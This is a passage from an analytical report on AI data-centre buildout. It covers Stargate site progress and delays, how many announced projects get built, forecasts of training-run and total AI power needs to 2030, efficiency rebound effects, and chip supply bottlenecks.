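| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Laying foundations | No operating capacity in June data |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared | No operating capacity in June data |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW of IT power for 1 November, which is about 1.15 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Abilene is therefore almost complete, and it raised the operating share of the seven-site plan from about 3% to about 12% in just over six months.

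In April, Epoch AI expected the five other large sites to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still gave that date for the New Mexico site in September. Work on the five began between mid-2025 and early 2026, so each has about three years, compared with about two and a half for Abilene. That is not especially fast for any one site, although several are larger than Abilene. Building all five at once is harder, because they need about 8 GW of equipment and power in the same two years.

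Some dates have already moved. In September 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank planned to develop the Milam and Lordstown sites, with room for 1.5 GW, over the next 18 months, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers*. Epoch AI expects the full Milam site to be complete more than a year and a half after that period ends. Most of the Lordstown site is a factory for servers and other equipment, and the town has banned future data centres.

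These sites will supply little of the 10 GW that OpenAI forecasts for the spring of 2027. By then Abilene should be complete and part of Shackelford County may be open, but together they would provide less than 2 GW. OpenAI also rents computing from Microsoft and other cloud companies, so the forecast is not impossible. But 10 GW would equal almost two-thirds of the IT power at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, including those that serve Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

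### Delays and cancellations

Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, began putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and had them operating a year later, the fastest build Cleanview had measured. Progress then slowed. Crusoe began the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026, but Cleanview found that they were still not online in June. Epoch AI had expected them in late May, and it also moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November.

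Even after it opened, the Abilene site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. Crusoe had built its own gas plant there because the grid could not supply enough power in time. New Carlisle, which uses grid power, passed 1 GW when Abilene had about a fifth as much capacity.

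In March 2026 the New Mexico Land Office blocked a pipeline meant to bring gas to the Stargate site in Doña Ana County. Two trackers disagree about how serious the problem is. Cleanview warned that the project could fall years behind if environmental groups also slow the federal permit, but Epoch AI kept its 2028 completion date for the project.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has been delayed less. The first phase opened about a month after the March 2026 date in Epoch AI's forecast, but completion of the whole site has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

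Cancellations do not always reduce the world's total capacity. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW, and Epoch AI expects chips to be running there in 2027. OpenAI said it would move its planned capacity to other locations. If it does, its withdrawal from the expansion will have increased the number of sites under construction. The British project that OpenAI paused and the Norwegian one it dropped more clearly affect its own plans, though other tenants could use those sites too.

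Companies are also responding to delay by using smaller sites. Anthropic's willingness to take sites of 50 MW suggests that large blocks of power are hard to get quickly. A company would need 20 such sites to reach one gigawatt, and many would be too small for Epoch AI's database. Counts of giant campuses may therefore miss a growing share of the capacity AI companies use.

### Why connection requests overstate demand

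Grid companies keep lists of data centres that have asked for a connection, and these often include far more than developers could build. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would also need far more power than the local grids can support at peak, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the IEA's outlook. The IEA added that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

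The Texas list probably overstates how much will be built, because applying for a connection costs little compared with building a data centre. If every project on the list were built, data centres in Texas would need more electricity than all the state's homes, offices and factories use together on the hottest afternoons. Where a grid company connects projects in the order they apply, a developer gains by applying early, before it has a tenant or financing. It can also apply in several places for one data centre and build wherever it gets an answer first. Each grid company then counts the data centre's full demand, although at most one will have to supply it.

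Glenn Rickson, an analyst at S&P Global, says speculative requests also "artificially inflate the demand outlook" in Europe. He suggests connecting projects in the order they are ready. Until grid companies do that, the length of a queue is poor evidence of how much power developers will use, although it is good evidence that they want it.

### What share of announced projects get built?

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) uses public announcements rather than grid requests. It identifies 377 proposals worldwide, each for a data centre of more than 100 MW. Proposals from 2021 to 2023 add up to 36 GW, those from 2024 to 89 GW and those from 2025 to 181 GW. The total of 306 GW covers AI and all other uses.

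Uptime expects developers to build half of the proposed sites, and half of those built to reach their planned power. It multiplies the two shares and concludes that 25% of the planned power will come into use.

Some evidence supports the first half of that calculation. Of the projects that companies proposed between 2021 and 2024, 12% had early phases running by the time of the report, and another 37% were moving ahead but not yet live. Developers had formally cancelled only 3%. The remaining 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled. Uptime treats most of these as failures, but a stalled project can restart, sometimes under a new owner. Its estimate also has no deadline, so Uptime would count a site that opens in 2033 as a success, even though it would not help a company meet a 2030 target.

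The second half is weaker, because the multiplication leaves out the power from sites that are built smaller than planned. If half of the built sites reach their full size and the others average half of it, the built sites would supply 75% of their planned power, and the overall share would be 37.5% instead of 25%. For 25% to be right, the sites that fall short would have to provide almost no power, or more projects would have to fail than Uptime assumes.

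The estimate may also be too high, because Uptime's evidence on completion counts projects rather than gigawatts, and the biggest proposals may be the least likely to succeed. The average proposal grew from 500 MW in 2021–2024 to about 1.4 GW in 2025. The largest on Uptime's list is an 11 GW campus in Amarillo, Texas, which the developer Fermi America later enlarged to 17 GW. The campus had no tenant and no buildings in April 2026, according to Energy Central. The seven largest proposals make up 45 GW, or 15% of the total, so if a few of them failed, the gigawatts built would fall by a much larger share than the number of projects.

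### Low and high completion rates

Uptime's 25% is a reasonable low rate. A high rate of 50% would mean that developers build half of the proposed power and that every site they build reaches its full size. AI accounted for about 58% of the power in the 2025 proposals. Applying that share to earlier years gives a rough total, though it probably overstates AI's part.

| | Announced | 25% completed | 50% completed |
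|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals over 100 MW, 2021–2025 | 306 GW | 77 GW | 153 GW |
| AI's part, at the 2025 share | 177 GW | 44 GW | 88 GW |

The IEA's count makes the low figure for AI look somewhat pessimistic. Its 93 sites will have about 50 GW if developers finish them all, which is 28% of the 177 GW, and other proposals could still go ahead. If developers finish only half of the remaining 33 GW, the sites would have about 34 GW. Projects already under construction have passed some of the obstacles that stop proposals that exist only on paper, so a rate nearer the high end suits them better.

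New announcements will also add to these totals. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 more proposals of over 100 MW in the first half of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Many of the new sites could not open before the end of the decade even if construction went well.

OpenAI wants 30 GW by 2030, which would be about two-thirds of all AI capacity in the low case and a third in the high case. Anthropic, Google, Meta and others are competing for the same sites. If OpenAI's projects succeeded at these rates, it would have to secure 60 to 120 GW to end up with 30. It may need less, because projects with signed leases and a known tenant should be built more often than the average proposal.

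## How much computing will AI need by 2030?

Completion rates indicate how much capacity developers may finish, but not whether AI companies will need it. Forecasters have estimated the power needed for the largest single training run, which influences the size of the biggest sites, and the total power needed for all AI work.

### The largest training run

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) contains a detailed forecast for a single run, which Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, a nonprofit energy research institute. A run needs more power if it involves more computation. It needs less if the hardware does more computation per watt, or if the developer spreads the work over more days. The yearly growth in power is therefore:

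growth in training computation ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 20 times as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-4, released two years earlier. The researchers expected this growth to continue in the near term because larger runs had kept producing better models. They thought it would almost certainly slow by the 2030s, because at this pace the cost of the hardware roughly doubles every year.

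Hardware efficiency had improved by 26% a year in a broad set of GPUs and by 40% a year among nine widely used AI chips. The researchers used the average, 33%, as their low figure. Their high figure, 52%, assumes that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic also doubles efficiency once over five years. Newer chips are in line with the low figure. A GB200 does 1.76 times as much computing per watt as an H100, and the two generations began shipping about two years apart, a gain of about 33% a year. Most frontier runs probably use 8-bit arithmetic already, so developers have less to gain from the switch.

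Training runs for the largest models have lengthened by about 50% a year since 2018, and many now take around 100 days. They cannot keep lengthening at that rate, because a developer that starts later, with better chips and methods, can finish on the same day with a better model. On those grounds, Sevilla and colleagues calculated in 2022 that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months. Competition favours much shorter runs, and EPRI therefore assumes in its forecast that runs will lengthen by only 10–20% a year. At 15%, a run would last about 200 days by 2030.

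With middle values for all three factors, power grows about 2.6-fold a year (4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15)). EPRI's range, based on random draws from each interval, is 2.2 to 2.9. The historical trend line stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, below the 150 MW of the site that trained Grok 3. Five years of growth from there gives:

80 MW × 2.2⁵ ≈ 4 GW

80 MW × 2.9⁵ ≈ 16 GW

Both figures are for facility power at the start of 2030. The low end also matches the trend from 2018 to 2025, when power for the largest runs grew 2.2-fold a year.

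Growth in computation affects the result most. The table shows the result when one factor changes and the other two stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Yearly growth | Power at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.6-fold to 4.9-fold | 4.2 to 19 GW |
| Hardware efficiency | 52% to 33% | 6.4 to 12.6 GW |
| Run length | 20% to 10% | 7.2 to 11.2 GW |

The factors affect one another. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If runs stop getting longer, developers can either accept slower growth or maintain it by buying more chips, which raises the power they need. EPRI's higher figures assume that developers buy more chips.

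### What the 2026 runs show

GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for slower growth. If reports that it trained on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days are right, its training took no longer than Grok 3's, which may have lasted about 120 days. Its estimated training computation of 1.6 to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP is three to four times Grok 4's. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4 appeared roughly 14 months apart, so computation grew by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4 a year, which is below the low end of EPRI's interval.

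The power for GPT-6 Astra is closer to the forecast. EPRI's growth rates imply 0.26 to 0.40 GW in mid-2026, and the run would have needed about 0.3 GW. That is twice the 0.15 GW capacity of the site associated with Grok 4, although xAI was expanding the site at the time and may have drawn more than that.

One run is weak evidence, and other developers may have done larger runs without publishing the details. Epoch AI (2026) also gives a higher long-term growth rate for frontier language models, fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, with the other factors unchanged, the largest run would need more than 20 GW by 2030.

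If power instead doubles every year from 0.3 GW in mid-2026, the largest run will need about 3.4 GW at the start of 2030 and 6.8 GW at the end. The lower half of EPRI's range therefore looks more likely than the upper half, and the cost of larger clusters is another reason to think so. The IEA (2026) estimates that an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At those prices, a 4 GW cluster would cost $160 billion to $200 billion, and a 16 GW cluster $640 billion to $800 billion.

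Anthropic expected much faster growth. In its July 2025 policy paper, *Build AI in America*, the company anticipated using 2 GW for a single run in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. According to EPRI, it had earlier predicted 5 GW by 2027. Going from 0.3 GW to 2 GW by the end of 2027 would take a nearly sevenfold increase in about a year and a half. A few operating sites could already power a 1 GW run, so a lack of large sites does not rule out such a jump.

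### Splitting one run across many sites

A 5 or 10 GW training run would need more power than any single site now under construction is likely to have by 2028. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes how a developer could split a 10 GW run among 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The sites would be next to gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States that each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity.

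The design uses data parallelism, in which every site has a complete copy of the model. At each step, the developer divides a batch of training data among the sites in proportion to their computing power. Each site calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change based on its share of the data. The sites then exchange and combine these results, called gradients, and apply the same update to every copy.

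The 23 sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times Grok 4's, in about 100 days. Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It estimated that each batch could usefully contain about 1.1 billion tokens, so the run would need about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds.

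Splitting the run is practical only if the exchange takes a small part of those 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI set a limit of 5%, or about 250 milliseconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, and sending the gradients at 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second takes nearly 200 more, for a total of about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

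Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but a network with that capacity would be fairly cheap to build on land. Epoch AI estimated $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres, which doesn't include about $150 billion for the server racks.

Epoch AI doubted that these particular plants could spare so much power, and chose them to show what nearby grids might offer. Building at 23 sites also requires 23 sets of permits and local workforces, and each link between them adds a possible point of failure. A single large site can run any training method, including future ones that need much more communication. Epoch AI therefore expected companies to secure the largest sites they could and to split training runs only when they had no better option.

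Companies have already split training across data centres on a smaller scale. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Newer methods need less communication. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), separate groups of chips train at their own pace and combine their results through a central system. The resulting models performed about as well as those trained the standard way, even when the researchers deliberately caused hardware failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a test with a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method is promising but unproven at the size of Epoch AI's hypothetical model, which is 6,000 times as large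 as the one tested.

These methods let a company connect its own data centres. Training can also be spread over the internet across thousands of strangers' computers. This approach is growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks such projects are unlikely to gather enough computing for a frontier model this decade.

Splitting a training run across several data centers makes it easier to find sites, because each one needs a smaller grid connection. It does not reduce the number of chips or the total power needed, so it does not help with a shortage of electricity.

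### Forecasts of the total

At the start of 2025, the largest training run used about 1.5% of the world's AI power capacity (150 MW of roughly 10 GW). Other developers have their own training runs, and developers also need computing for experiments and for serving customers.

EPRI and Epoch AI projected AI's power capacity in 2030 in several ways, starting from 10 GW worldwide in early 2025, half of it in the United States. The installed power of Nvidia's chips had been growing by about 64% a year, which would lead to 120 GW by 2030. Growth of 70% a year, a middle estimate of how fast chip production could expand, would lead to 140 GW. If the largest cloud companies kept raising their spending by 40% a year, the total would reach 100 GW. Epoch AI concluded that more than 100 GW worldwide and more than 50 GW in the United States was plausible.

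The same analysis includes a low case of 60 GW worldwide, based on a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that spending on AI infrastructure would grow by only 5% a year, from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. That forecast was soon out of date. In April 2026 the IEA expected the largest technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75% that year. The low case could still come true if spending collapsed later.

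Anthropic forecast in 2025 that the United States would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. It expected a handful of companies to run 5 GW training clusters, for a total of 20 to 25 GW, and noted that many experts thought inference would need as much or more. It also cited higher forecasts, including one of 117 GW worldwide by 2028 from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic was asking the government for faster permits and grid connections, so it had a reason to emphasise high demand.

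In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that US AI data centres could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. For comparison, all American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Ostrovsky also describes data-centre power as doubling every year, but the 100 GW forecast must assume slower growth. If half of the world's 30 GW of AI data-centre power was in the United States at the end of 2025, five yearly doublings would bring the US total to 480 GW by the end of 2030.

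According to Tom's Hardware, the IEA's 2026 outlook forecasts that the capacity of data centres of every kind will grow from 120 GW to 240 GW by 2030, with AI accounting for three-quarters of the increase, or 90 GW. The forecast allows for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, which the agency said "moderate our outlook", according to Asianet Newsable. It is therefore closer to what suppliers can deliver. EPRI did not model such limits in detail, so its figures are closer to what companies would use if they could get it.

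### Putting the forecasts on one footing

To compare the forecasts, we need to convert each one to worldwide facility power for AI alone. The table below doubles the US totals because EPRI assumes that half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States. The US share may be larger, which would make the world totals lower.

The IEA's figures are harder to convert into gigawatts because it is unclear how heavily it expects the new capacity to run. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that AI data centres will use an additional 350 TWh a year within four years. The agency's April projection gives nearly the same increase. It has annual electricity use by all data centres rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and AI accounts for three-quarters of that increase, or 349 TWh. The IEA also expected electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple, which, with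 an increase of 350 TWh, implies a rise from about 175 to 525 TWh.

Using 525 TWh a year means drawing 60 GW on average. Data centres usually draw 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so this would require 75 to 100 GW of capacity. The same calculation for 2025 gives 25 to 33 GW, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW. Adding the IEA's 90 GW of new capacity to those 30 GW gives 120 GW, so the table shows a range of 75 to 120 GW.

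| Forecast | As stated | AI worldwide | Yearly growth from 30 GW at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, low case | 60 GW worldwide by 2030 | 60 GW | 15% |
| IEA, 2026 | 120 GW more data-centre capacity by 2030, 75% for AI | 75–120 GW | 20–32% |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, main cases | 100–140 GW worldwide by 2030 | 100–140 GW | 27–36% |
| Anthropic | 50 GW in the US by 2028 | 100 GW by 2028 | 49% |
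| Ostrovsky | 100 GW in the US by 2030 | 200 GW | 46% |
| Doubling every year | None | 960 GW | 100% |

The growth rates are calculated through the end of the stated year. EPRI's calculations stop at the start of 2030, and reaching 100 GW by then would take annual growth of 35%, rather than the 27% needed to reach it by the end of that year.

A total of 100 GW by the end of 2030 now looks cautious. It would require an average of 14 GW of new capacity a year. The world may have added about that much in 2026, judging by the rough estimate of 44 GW for late November, in which case construction would not have to speed up. Epoch AI found that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency improves by 40% a year, so the electricity those chips need grows by nearly 80% a year. The IEA's forecast therefore depends on shortages slowing this growth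 soon.

Doubling every year is much harder to believe. To reach 960 GW, the world would have to add 480 GW in 2030 alone, almost as much power as the United States uses on average. If it ran at 60–80% of capacity, AI computing would use between a sixth and a fifth of the world's electricity, compared with the 3% the IEA expects for all data centres.

Company targets are more consistent with a worldwide total of 200 GW in 2030 than with 100 GW. If Meta's "tens of gigawatts" means 20 GW, Meta and OpenAI together want about 50 GW by 2030. That would be half of a 100 GW total, before counting Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic or any Chinese company. By comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

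The forecasts for single runs are also consistent with a larger total. If total AI capacity were 100 GW, a 16 GW run would use 16% of it, more than OpenAI's entire share at the end of 2025. So either the total will be well above 100 GW, the largest run will be closer to 4 GW than 16 GW, or one developer will control a much larger share of the world's computing.

### Research, customers and agents

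Ordinary chatbot use accounts for little of the expected growth. According to the IEA, if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, or an average of under half a gigawatt.

Reasoning, video generation and agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short chatbot prompt. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours. An agent's task that takes 500 times as much would use 300 watt-hours, and a billion such tasks a day would draw 12.5 GW on average. That many tasks is conceivable, since ChatGPT alone had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. Most of them do not give an agent work every day, though, and the forecasts for inference depend heavily on how many will.

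Research and internal use took most of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 and had grown about fivefold in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. The cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, so their share of the computing bill fell from its earlier level of at most 44%.

Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available computing, so this split does not show that customer demand was weak. When capacity is short, a company has to choose between serving more people now and developing the next model, and Anthropic put most of its computing into development.

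Other companies have divided their computing differently. According to EPRI, Facebook reported in 2022 that 70% of its AI power capacity went to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. Google had used 60% of its machine-learning energy for inference. Both figures predate the current race to train very large language models.

Erdil (2024) argued on economic grounds that developers do best by dividing computing about equally between training and inference. They can train more to get a model that does the same work with less computing, or train less and let the model compute for longer on each question. The argument suggests that a lasting shift to inference alone is less likely, but it would fail if larger training runs stopped improving models.

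Customers pay for inference as they use it, while investors pay for much of the research in the expectation of future customers. Research computing can therefore grow faster than sales for a while, but it can also shrink abruptly if investors lose confidence. A forecast that extends recent growth in total power assumes that neither group will cut its spending.

The balance between training and inference affects where companies build. Inference can run at many smaller sites, while a large training run needs sites with very fast connections. If most computing goes to inference, AI computing could total 100 GW or more without any 5 GW campus.

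### Will efficiency reduce demand?

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that it might seem to need less power in future. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The IEA reports that energy use per task is falling at least tenfold a year. If energy use falls as fast as cost, work that takes 1 GW today will take about 77 MW in a year and 6 MW in two.

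Forecasters have overestimated computing's electricity use before. In a 1999 Forbes article, *Dig more coal — the PCs are coming*, Huber and Mills predicted that the digital economy could use half of American electricity within a decade. US data centres used 4.4% in 2023, although that figure excludes personal computers and telephone networks. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the computing work done by the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose by only about 6%.

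Some of the energy savings of the 2010s are no longer available. Operators had moved work from small, wasteful server rooms into large data centres with much better cooling. The industry's average ratio of total energy use to energy used by computing equipment fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, according to EPRI. Google's ratio is already about 1.1, and since it cannot go below 1, better cooling could save Google at most about 9% of its power. Chips and software can still become much more efficient.

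More recent forecasts have been too low. In 2023 Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, expected AI data centres to need 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that AI had passed that level by the end of 2025. EPRI's starting point of 10 GW at the start of 2025 may also have been too low, since growth of 70% would have brought it to 17 GW by the end of the year instead of 30 GW. Part of that gap probably comes from different ways of counting chips. The IEA has done better so far, as data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projections.

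AI's electricity use has grown despite gains in efficiency because people are giving AI more work. Economists call this a rebound effect. If energy per task falls tenfold and people do more than ten times as many tasks, total energy use rises. In 2025, energy per task fell at least tenfold, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. If those data centres had used all their electricity for the same kind of task before and after the change, the number of tasks would have grown at least 15-fold.

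The number of active users grew only about threefold, so most of the increase must have come from more work per user, harder tasks, and training. The calculation is crude because people move to larger models and longer tasks as these become affordable, which uses up the savings.

Developers have also used more computation as their algorithms became more efficient. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a language model of a given quality by about two-thirds a year, according to EPRI, while total training computation has grown more than fourfold. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention for training models with about a tenth of the computation of similar American ones. Every large US cloud company then announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year. Some of those increases may have been planned already, but the companies did not decide to build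 less after the news.

The evidence so far favours the rebound, but it comes from a period of shortage. While customers are waiting for capacity, a company can sell whatever computing its engineers save, so efficiency gains don't leave chips idle. Once supply catches up, the outcome will depend on whether people still have enough valuable work for AI to do.

GPU rental prices would be an early sign of whether efficiency is outrunning demand. If it is, older chips should become cheap to rent and newly finished sites should struggle to find tenants, even as AI companies cut their prices. If demand is keeping up, older chips should stay in heavy use until they cost more to power than their work is worth. Developers will also have less reason to build multi-gigawatt clusters if larger training runs stop improving models, whatever happens to inference demand.

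AI companies could provide more direct evidence by publishing how usage changes after a price cut. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If computing per task fell by the same proportion, customers would have to run about 67% more tasks to keep their total computing use from falling. The IEA has asked the industry to disclose energy use more systematically, which would allow the same test across many companies.

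## Can enough chips be made?

If demand grows as fast as most forecasters expect, a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands will have to supply most of the parts. By the last quarter of 2025, the five biggest chip designers had delivered about 20 million AI chips, around half of them from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia, Google and Amazon all pay other companies to manufacture the chips they design.

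### From lithography machine to server

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon discs, called wafers, by shining light through a stencil. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce it. Inside each machine, a laser hits falling droplets of tin, which give off the light, and mirrors made by the German company Zeiss focus it. A machine costs $300–400 million. ASML assembles and tests it, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then rebuilds and retests it, which takes many months.

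ASML (2026) estimated that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. In October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that this would not fully meet demand in either year and that the company might expand further in 2028, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

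Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In 2026 the main AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin, began moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre (3 nm) process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving little for phones and ordinary processors.

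TSMC cannot add much capacity quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the machines stand. Building a new factory takes two to four years, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Customers have booked all of TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028 and all the output of a fourth Arizona factory that TSMC had not started building.

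TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. That now looks optimistic, because by October ASML's largest customers expected demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary working memory (DRAM), and the generation introduced in 2026 takes nearly four times as much. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to stay "substantially short of the demand for the foreseeable future". SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the shortage could last until 2030. Samsung has warned of weak sales of consumer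 devices, which would free some memory for AI, but Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% fall in those sales would release only about 3% of the world's DRAM.

Memory makers also have less reason now to switch production to HBM, because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it is about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts, or more so.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one chip. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, was the most constrained step in production in early 2025, when the four largest US designers of AI chips used 99% of the supply, according to Epoch AI. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and their share fell to 84% by the end of the year. Industry reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 a year later. Other companies, including Amkor and Intel, can do similar work.

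Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the chips into servers and racks. They depend on many smaller suppliers, including Chinese circuit board makers, but should be able to expand faster than chip factories because they don't need cleanrooms or EUV machines.

Chipmakers were slow to expand partly because they had lost money on earlier expansions. The memory industry had more than 20 large producers in the 1990s, and repeated gluts reduced it to three. TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the boom in AI spending. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI is real.

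### What one gigawatt takes

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that making a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm, and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.

Patel did not say how many GPUs this would make, but his colleagues calculated that about 109,000 wafers at 3 nm would be enough for 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 GPUs, or one for every 2.8 kilowatts of the gigawatt. That is close to the 2.9 kilowatts of facility power that a GB200 needs at a peak PUE of 1.4. Rubin draws more than a GB200, so Patel may mean a gigawatt of IT power. If so, a gigawatt of facility power would need 17–29% fewer chips.

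Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Assuming eight stacks per GPU, a gigawatt needs about 2.8 million stacks.

To find the number of EUV machines, Patel counted how many times a wafer has to pass through one. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 passes, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million. The other wafers, mostly memory, bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

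75 × 8,760 hours × 0.90 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. The machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the finished gigawatt. The table scales up his estimate, assuming that every chip is a Rubin and that the machines get no faster.

| | 1 GW a year | 10 GW | 52 GW | 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs | 0.35 million | 3.5 million | 18 million | 35 million |
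| 3 nm wafers | 55,000 | 0.55 million | 2.9 million | 5.5 million |
| 5 nm wafers | 6,000 | 60,000 | 0.31 million | 0.6 million |
| DRAM wafers | 170,000 | 1.7 million | 8.8 million | 17 million |
| HBM stacks | 2.8 million | 28 million | 146 million | 280 million |
| EUV machines in use all year | 3.5 | 35 | 182 | 350 |

### How many gigawatts of chips are shipped each year?

Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW covers all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, not just those sold that year. Subtracting EPRI's estimate of 10 GW for the start of 2025 leaves 20 GW for the chips sold during the year. Estimating from sales growth instead gives about 13 GW. Judging by Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the power that newly sold chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year, and if that power had always grown at this rate, 2025 would account for 44% of the total.

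Nvidia's figures fit this range. Epoch AI notes that the company reported shipping 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, nearly all of them within the previous year. At 2.9 kilowatts each, they would need almost 9 GW. That total excludes Nvidia's older GPUs, its sales in November and December, and every other company's chips, so 13 GW is probably low.

If shipments grew another 1.8-fold in 2026, they totalled 24 to 36 GW. Patel expected US data centres to add about 20 GW that year. The US has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that share, 20 GW in the US would mean about 28 GW worldwide.

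Chip production does not need to grow much to reach the lower forecasts for 2030. If it stayed at the 2026 level, the world would have 150 to 210 GW of AI chips by the end of 2030, before subtracting any that owners retire. Adding a gigawatt a week would be harder, because it would take 1.4 to 2.2 times as many chips each year as the whole world received in 2026.

### Which step limits output first?

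The next table converts recent capacity at each step into gigawatts a year, as if AI could have all of it.

| Step | Recent capacity | Equivalent in AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 1.6 million a year, at the rate of late 2025 | 29 GW a year |
| HBM | About 35 billion gigabits, the demand for 2026 | 43 GW a year |
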